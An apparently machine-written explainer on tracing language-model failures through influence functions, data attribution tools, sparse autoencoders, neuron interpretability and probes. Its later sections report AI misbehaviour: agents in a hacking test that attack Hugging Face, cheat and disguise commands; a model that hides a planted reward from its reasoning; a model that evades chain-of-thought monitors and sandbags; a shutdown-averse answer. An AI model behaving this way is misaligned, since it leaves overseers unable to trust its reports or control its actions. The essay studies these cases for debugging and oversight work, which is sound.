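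- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push from z into an estimate of how far the weights would move before the loss on the other data stopped them.
- ∇f(w) is the gradient of the behaviour, and the superscript T means that the formula multiplies it by the rest entry by entry and adds up the products. This converts the movement of the weights into a change in f.

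With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes it by about −I(z)/N.

A model with a single weight w is trained to predict the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(w − z)² on each number z. Training sets w to their average, 3. If the behaviour of interest is the prediction itself, then f(w) = w and its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is also 1. For the number 6, the gradient of the loss is w − z = −3, so its influence is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change w by −3/3 = −1, to 2.

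The true average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the estimate has the right sign but is a third too small. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and would be 0.1% with 1,000 numbers. A large neural network is harder to handle because its loss can have many low points, training usually stops before reaching one, and H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to a model of that size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The largest model in earlier work had 300 million weights. They considered only the weights in the MLPs, treated each layer separately and approximated its part of H with much smaller matrices, so that multiplying by the inverse took fairly little computation.

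They still had to compute a gradient for every training sequence they wanted to consider. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which they estimated to be in the millions of dollars, and in the simplest version it would have to be repeated for each behaviour. The fourth premise of the strong claim is correct for that version.

Grosse and colleagues found two ways round this. The first was to compute gradients only for the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, though this misses text with a similar meaning in different words. The second was to compress the gradients of many queries so that they fitted in memory together, then compare each training gradient with all of them as it was computed. With the second method, the team scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, still a fraction of the corpus.

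One output traced was an answer in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training sequences shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequence was a passage of science fiction in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests the larger model was drawing on stories about similar situations.

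Influence was also spread across many training sequences. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplied the probability of the answer by about 2.7. Among eight queries plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. A fault learned in pretraining may therefore not come from any single document, and removing the most influential one could leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

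### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used their TrackStar method to scan the entire training corpus of a model with 8 billion weights. The corpus contained 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million passages. Exact leave-one-out retraining, which retrains the model without each passage in turn, would have needed 365 million training runs.

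TrackStar computes each passage's gradient once, rescales it to reduce the effect of unusually large entries, and compresses it from billions of numbers to 65,536. It saves the results in an index, which took up 87 terabytes. To trace an answer, it computes and compresses the answer's gradient in the same way, then finds the passages whose gradients point in the most similar direction.

Computing all those gradients takes roughly as much arithmetic as one pass of training over the corpus, or about half of what the model's two-pass training took. The resulting index can then be used for any number of questions. Current models are trained on far more text, and an index of the same design for a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens would take up about 2.5 petabytes.

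Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 simple facts. They couldn't retrain the model without each passage, so they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the ten passages ranked highest for a fact. On average, this raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% for TrackStar's passages, compared with 0.83% for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search. This suggests that TrackStar was better at finding text that affects the model, though one extra step on a passage is a poor substitute for retraining without it.

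BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, putting such a passage in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. The text that most affects an answer often does not support it. For example, the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The name may have led the model to output an Ethiopian city.

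The team also tried TrackStar on 1,592 answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of these it found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the expected answer for Ricky Gervais was "comedian", and the model had said "actor". Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from incomplete information. Some passages were irrelevant. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics.

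Success on a small test is weak evidence that a method will work on a whole corpus. Chang and colleagues also tried TRAK, an earlier gradient method, and scored it by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first passage that states the fact. TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 sentences, but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) had reached a low point of the loss. Their more basic objection was that a change in the weights does not reliably correspond to a change in behaviour.

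Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows the true causes of most behaviours. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses a common workaround, planting a few bad examples in a clean dataset and checking whether a method finds them. Planted examples may be easier to find than the diffuse causes Grosse and colleagues describe.

### Random seeds and data order

Critics also object that influence estimates change when a model is retrained from different random weights or with its data in a different order. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared the scores of training examples between pairs of such runs. Every method it tested was extremely sensitive to the initial weights, and influence functions and leave-one-out retraining itself were the least stable.

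Leave-one-out retraining is supposed to measure a training example's influence exactly, so if its results change from one run to the next, bad approximations can't be the only cause of the instability. An example may really have mattered in one run and not in another.

The objection is decisive only if there must be one answer for all runs. An engineer preparing the next model wants to know what removing an example would do on average, since the new run will have its own random start. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) redefines the target as how the distribution of outputs, over many possible training runs, depends on the dataset. This definition also picks up examples that make the outcome more variable without changing its average. The paper shows that influence functions arise naturally from this definition, without assuming that the loss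 has a single low point.

Someone investigating a failure of an existing model wants to know what happened in the particular training run that produced it, so the random starting weights and the order of the data matter. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that an approach called unrolled differentiation can take the actual order of the batches into account.

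Better methods also reduce the instability. *f-INE* (2025) compares its estimates with those of LESS across three random seeds. On the full dataset, the ratio of the standard deviation of each example's score to the size of its average was 64% lower for the new method.

Estimates of influence seem steadier for large groups of examples than for single ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least during the training of models with 160 million and 410 million weights. The pattern was broadly the same across different initial weights and data orders, except in one run that failed. Both models are small, but the result is encouraging for repairs because engineers more often remove or reweight a whole source of data than a single document.

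### Training in several stages

Chatbots are trained in several stages, which is a serious problem for influence functions. Bae and colleagues explain that the formula uses only the final weights and assumes that they are the best possible for all the training data together. After fine-tuning, the weights may no longer be the best for the pretraining data, some of which the model has partly forgotten. The formula also cannot represent when the model was trained on an example. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, so their shutdown example shows why the model could give such an answer, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

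Unrolled differentiation avoids these assumptions. It treats training as one calculation and works backwards through every update, from the final weights to the step where the example appeared. The obstacle is storage, because the method needs the weights from every step. With 16-bit numbers, one copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes, so storing 100,000 steps would take 1.6 petabytes.

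Bae and colleagues propose a compromise called SOURCE. It divides training into segments, which can match the actual stages, and assumes that the gradients and the curvature of the loss behave similarly throughout each segment. It therefore needs only a few saved checkpoints, six in their experiments. SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples and retraining better than existing methods did, on tasks including image classification and language modelling.

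Tracing behaviour to reinforcement learning is harder still. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes attribution in this stage as a critical gap. The model generates its own training examples as it learns, so removing one reward would change its later answers and therefore the rest of its training data. OpenAI's goblins came from a reward in this stage, which OpenAI found by comparing scores rather than estimating influence.

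### Matching text and reporting sources

Two other kinds of tool need much less computation than influence functions because they address easier questions. One is *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. For the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, from every stage of training. On average, tracing a 458-token answer takes 4.46 seconds on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of fast disks and no GPU.

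OLMoTrace is this fast because its builders sorted the corpus in advance. They took the text that follows each position in the corpus and put all these continuations in alphabetical order. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary, and takes about 40 comparisons even in trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace finds the longest phrases in the answer that also appear in the corpus, keeps those made of the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by keyword relevance.

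When the model said that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, for instance, OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training data. A user could then open the original web page to judge the source. GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the fact from many paraphrases and produced the same sentence without that document.

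Small changes in wording can also defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matches, and OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than the paper's own method did.

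*DebugLM* takes a different approach, in which the model learns to name its own sources. During training, the developers show each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special debugging marker comes before the question and a tag naming the dataset comes after the answer. The model learns from both at once, by minimising

L = L_standard + β L_debug

where β sets how much the tagging counts. Users see normal answers, and a developer who adds the marker also gets the tag.

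The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion weights. They trained each on four datasets of example answers and then on a fifth with reinforcement learning. The models identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. When the researchers changed two datasets so that each answer was a single letter, methods that compared text failed badly, but the tags remained mostly correct. As a crude repair, a developer can also put a dataset's tag before a question, which makes the model refuse questions related to that dataset while answering others as usual.

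But the 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the datasets covered quite different subjects, including invented authors and medical questions, and a separate classifier with only 1 billion weights did slightly better, at about 98%. A correct tag may show only that the model recognises which dataset its answer resembles. Finding out whether the dataset caused the answer would still require training without it. Developers also can't add the tags to a model that has already finished training, and *DebugLM* leaves open whether they would work with millions of overlapping sources.

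## Whether the parts of a network have readable meanings

An engineer can trace a bad answer to a dataset or a reward without knowing what any neuron does, but tracing it inside the network requires parts with readable meanings. Ameisen's team could explain some of Claude's hallucinations because it had found a readable signal for a known person. It found this signal in a substitute network trained to imitate parts of Claude, not in Claude's own neurons. The second premise of the strong claim is that a network's parts have no readable meaning. If that is true, a list of the neurons active during a failure would not explain the failure.

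### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to only one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of polysemantic neurons from ResNet50, a network that classifies images. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Language models have both kinds of neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes one that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases.

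*NeuronScope* (2026) defines this more formally by sorting the pieces of text that most activate a neuron into K groups, one for each concept. The neuron is monosemantic if K = 1 and polysemantic if K is larger. K is partly a matter of judgement. Clock faces and combination locks, for example, could count as two concepts or as one, since both are round dials with marks around the edge. A dispute that began among researchers in October 2026 is largely about how to make that judgement.

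### Superposition

Superposition is the leading explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that a network represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a model has only two neurons but must keep track of three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is about chess and whether it is a recipe. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

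French = (1, 0)

chess = (−0.5, 0.87)

recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in that feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. A French text with neither of the other two features gives activations of (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. The negative totals become zero, so all three readings are correct.

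A French text about chess gives (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for chess and −1 for recipe, so both true features register at half strength. If all three features are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and all three readings are 0. This effect is called interference, and it occurs because three features are packed into two dimensions.

Sharing neurons causes few errors if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the texts that have any of them. But the neurons would be confusing to read one at a time. The second neuron is positive for chess and negative for recipes, which are unrelated. Packing features more tightly causes worse errors. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where a model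 might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* summarises experiments on toy models, which suggest that networks give the most common and important features their own neurons and make rarer ones share neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) derives a compatible result mathematically. If features are sparse and activations can't be negative, the best code gives each feature its own neuron, but spreads features across neurons when there are too few.

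However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a polysemantic neuron could arise, and the simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features could be represented across two neurons with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read each feature without interference.

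### How sparse autoencoders work

If features overlap, reading neurons one by one won't find them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given a vector of activations x, it computes:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The vector z has one entry for each latent, as researchers call an item in the dictionary, and there are usually many times more latents than numbers in x. Column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i stands for, and zᵢ is how much of it the reconstruction x̂ contains. Training minimises

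L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training also fixes the length of each direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

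This loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that if a few directions out of millions are enough to rebuild an activation, those directions are the model's own features. This sometimes seems to work. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014 that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. Its neurons included detectors for curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoders found curve detectors for missing angles and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

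To find out what a latent means, researchers usually have a person or a language model write a label that fits the inputs that activate it most. The label can fit those inputs and still be wrong about others, so researchers then test it on new ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for neurons, and the same test works for latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describes a neuron from its strongest examples. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new examples into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a transformer built to use few of them at a time averaged 0.866. That was 43% higher than the score for an ordinary transformer, which works out to about 0.61 for the ordinary one.

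Even a perfect score shows only that a latent is active when certain text is present, not that the model uses the latent. Changing the latent and observing the output gives stronger evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

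### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

The dictionary leaves out part of the network's activations. The reconstructions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, even though the largest dictionary had 34 million latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much such a gap matters. When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. An engineer who explains a failure only in terms of latents is therefore explaining a noticeably worse model, and the cause might be in what the autoencoder missed.

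The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents and were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Both dictionaries can still be useful, because one may have a latent for dogs where the other has separate latents for poodles and terriers. But it's hard to argue that a dictionary lists *the* features of a model if training from a new random start would produce mostly different ones.

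In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to the activations of untrained transformers with random weights. Automatic labels scored about as well on these latents as on latents from trained models. Even a random network produces similar activations whenever the same word appears, so an autoencoder can find structure that comes from the text rather than from training. A good label score is therefore poor evidence about what a model has learned unless a random network scores much lower on the same test.

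Simple methods can also do better than latents. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting and controlling concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The detection score was how often a method ranked a passage with the concept above one without it. Latents chosen by their labels scored about 0.70. A detector made by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it scored about 0.94. For control, the aim was to make the model write about the concept, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Latents scored about 0.17, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89.

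Much of the gap in detection came from bad labels. When the AxBench team used examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the score rose to about 0.92. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) likewise found that control improved two- to threefold when they chose latents by their effect on the output. So the dictionaries seem to contain useful directions, but an engineer who trains an autoencoder and then looks up a latent by its label may well get the wrong one.

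### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, thinks the field didn't need the dictionaries. He presented this view as a working hypothesis in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. His view carries some weight because he helped build the case he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 work that introduced the best-known polysemantic neurons, and he started OpenAI's project to label neurons automatically.

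The most famous of those neurons is in InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's face and a car's bonnet both contain. The V-shape explanation makes predictions that the label "cats and cars" does not. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The Hindustan Times reports that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

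Cammarata also revisits the one circuit that he and Chris Olah had presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from those dog neurons. He now reports that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits the pattern.

People could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this to design flaws that made the network's later layers overflow. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with newer design improvements, and judged 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron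 for each. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, the small versions should instead have been full of unrelated mixtures. These experiments are probably the best evidence in the essay, though they used image models. They are also weak evidence about the missing curve detectors, which were in InceptionV1's early layers, before the part of the network he blames.

His alternative explanation is recursive generalisation. As training goes on, a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable even though the first and last patterns look unrelated. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes another neuron that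 was active on "pr", on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded text containing words with "pr", and the Bengali also contained such words when translated.

In debugging, knowing one of a neuron's meanings is no help in guessing the rest if they are an arbitrary mixture, but it should help if the meanings grow by small steps, because the others should be similar. Still, an engineer who had labelled the neuron "iy" would not have predicted that it responds to "do it yourself", so even a clean neuron needs careful study.

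### How many neurons have one main meaning

Cammarata's figures for language models attracted the most attention. In 2023 he and his colleagues had been able to interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, by their most generous measure. With newer AI tools, the Hindustan Times reports, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative in such models, and each sign is a pole.)

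thezvi points out that the earlier figure of 1.7% and the new figure of 90% measure different things. The 2023 project asked GPT-4 to describe each neuron and scored how well the description accounted for the neuron's activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. A low score could therefore mean that the neuron had no clear meaning or that the explanation was bad. The new figures are based on a looser test, whether a neuron has one main meaning.

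The GPT-2 XL comparison is fairer because the model is the same. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough. The uncertainty comes from the criterion, since Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one views as a single thing. For example, the Titanic neuron's weak activations include stories about other voyages. He thinks the exact number matters little, and included it because early reviewers wanted one.

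IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. His objection is reasonable, since almost any collection of inputs has something in common if the description is vague enough. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

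*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two further objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That may be consistent with having labels for 90% of neurons, because researchers would still have to work out how the labelled neurons connect into circuits, groups of parts that together carry out a computation.

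### The technical paper and the replies to it

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If that holds generally, an engineer can ignore most weak activations, which are also the hardest to interpret. But the loss is an average, so it can hide rare cases in which weak activations matter a great deal, and engineers debugging a model are often interested in rare cases.

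The team then used a neuron's role in the computation to define what counts as a single meaning. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier parts of the network drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. One neuron was mainly about Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. This answers Nanda better than the essay did, because researchers can measure whether connections are similar, whereas two people can argue indefinitely over whether flames and foxes are alike.

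They also tested their descriptions of neurons in several ways:

- A second model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test fairly easy. Telling a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder.
- They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
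- They used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results largely answer Potts's complaint for this model. The essay says that models with up to trillions of weights look similar, but the paper measures sparsity only in this model.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000 because the larger models have so many more neurons. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the labels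 for a single token.

inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure looks less impressive once one counts the shared expert, an MLP that runs for every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. None of this shows that the neurons lack readable meanings, since the group measured how many neurons matter and not what they mean. Its test of the 90% claim is still to come.

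In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) approach unrelated meanings differently, by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. In an MLP, each neuron's activation multiplies one fixed column of W₂, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The neuron's contribution therefore always lies along the same line, whatever activated it.

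One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an existing automatic description based on those inputs did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Most earlier work judged neurons only by what activates them, which probably exaggerated how polysemantic they are.

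The second premise is therefore too strong for the models tested so far. Many neurons have meanings that people can state and test. However, the evidence is only weeks old, much of it comes from the company that made the claim, and nobody has shown that the labels cover the rare behaviours that matter most.

### Small circuits made of neurons

As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at Transluce had already shown in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, meaning that a small number of neurons can account for what the model actually computes. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.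 The method needed no extra training, such as training a sparse autoencoder.

Those researchers chose the behaviours in advance. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search that doesn't require this. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found thousands of groups of neurons that support common computations, including grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons, under 1% of those in a layer, passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. For the rest, the relevant groups may be larger or spread over several layers, or the search may have missed them.

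Readable neurons can already help with practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

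## Reading a model's state from its written reasoning and activations

Reading a model's state means finding out what the model represents at one moment, while tracing a computation means finding out how it got from its input to its output. Many debugging questions are only about state, and an engineer can often answer them without knowing what any single neuron does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

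An engineer might check whether Claude's activations represented the tool's result when it answered. If they didn't, the result may never have reached the model in a usable form. If they did, the model registered the result but disregarded it, which calls for a different fix. Either way, the engineer can choose where to look next without knowing exactly how the network arrived at 491.

### What transcripts can establish

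Text is the easiest record of a model's state to examine. A transcript contains what the model read and wrote, including any commands it ran and their results. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with the logs can search both without examining the network.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these records, they worked out the order of events and found that roughly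 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The chains of thought were most useful for explaining the agents' motives. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks, but they kept looking for ways to cheat. Their reasoning shows they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code obtained the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents' behaviour would have been very hard to explain from a list of their commands alone.

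However, logs can be incomplete or false. To test for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one command that an agent had disguised as a different command, although these were all small trials. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team relied on other AI agents to read them, and found that their work was often unreliable.

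The chains of thought may show what the agents were trying to do, but the investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model produces its chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in its design guarantees that the text mentions everything that affected the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the model's instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers, Claude gave an even number almost every time and never mentioned the reward in what it wrote. Only that line had changed, so it must have caused the switch. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

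Developers also use automatic monitors that read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well such monitoring can work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, reports that monitorability is lower for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes the decrease as "substantial" and present across most output lengths.

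In some tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. These results show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a code in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

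Future designs could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation between one written token and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

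A chain of thought that mentions a bad motive is still useful evidence for debugging, but the lack of any such mention is now weaker evidence that the model had no bad motive. OpenAI says developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Activations are the obvious place to look, and an engineer can record them whether or not the model writes anything about them.

### How a linear probe works

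A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a model represents its current prompt as a test. The steps are:

1. Write prompts with known labels. Half describe a test, and the other half describe the same situations without one.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save its residual stream at one layer and one token. Call this vector h.
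3. Average the vectors in each group and subtract the "ordinary" average from the "test" average. The result, d, is a direction that points towards "test".
4. Find the midpoint, m, between the two averages. Score any prompt by how far its activations lie from m along d, and count a positive score as a test.
5. Try the probe on new prompts, including kinds that were absent from the first step.

In symbols:

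score = d · (h − m)

Researchers often fit the direction with logistic regression instead. This method adjusts one weight for each number in h until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Subtracting averages is simpler and can work very well, as it did in the AxBench comparison.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the engineer starts with these four prompts:

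| Prompt | Activations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test A | (3, 1, 2) | 4.5 |
| Test B | (1, 3, 2) | 0.5 |
| Ordinary A | (1, 1, 1) | −0.5 |
| Ordinary B | (−1, 3, 1) | −4.5 |

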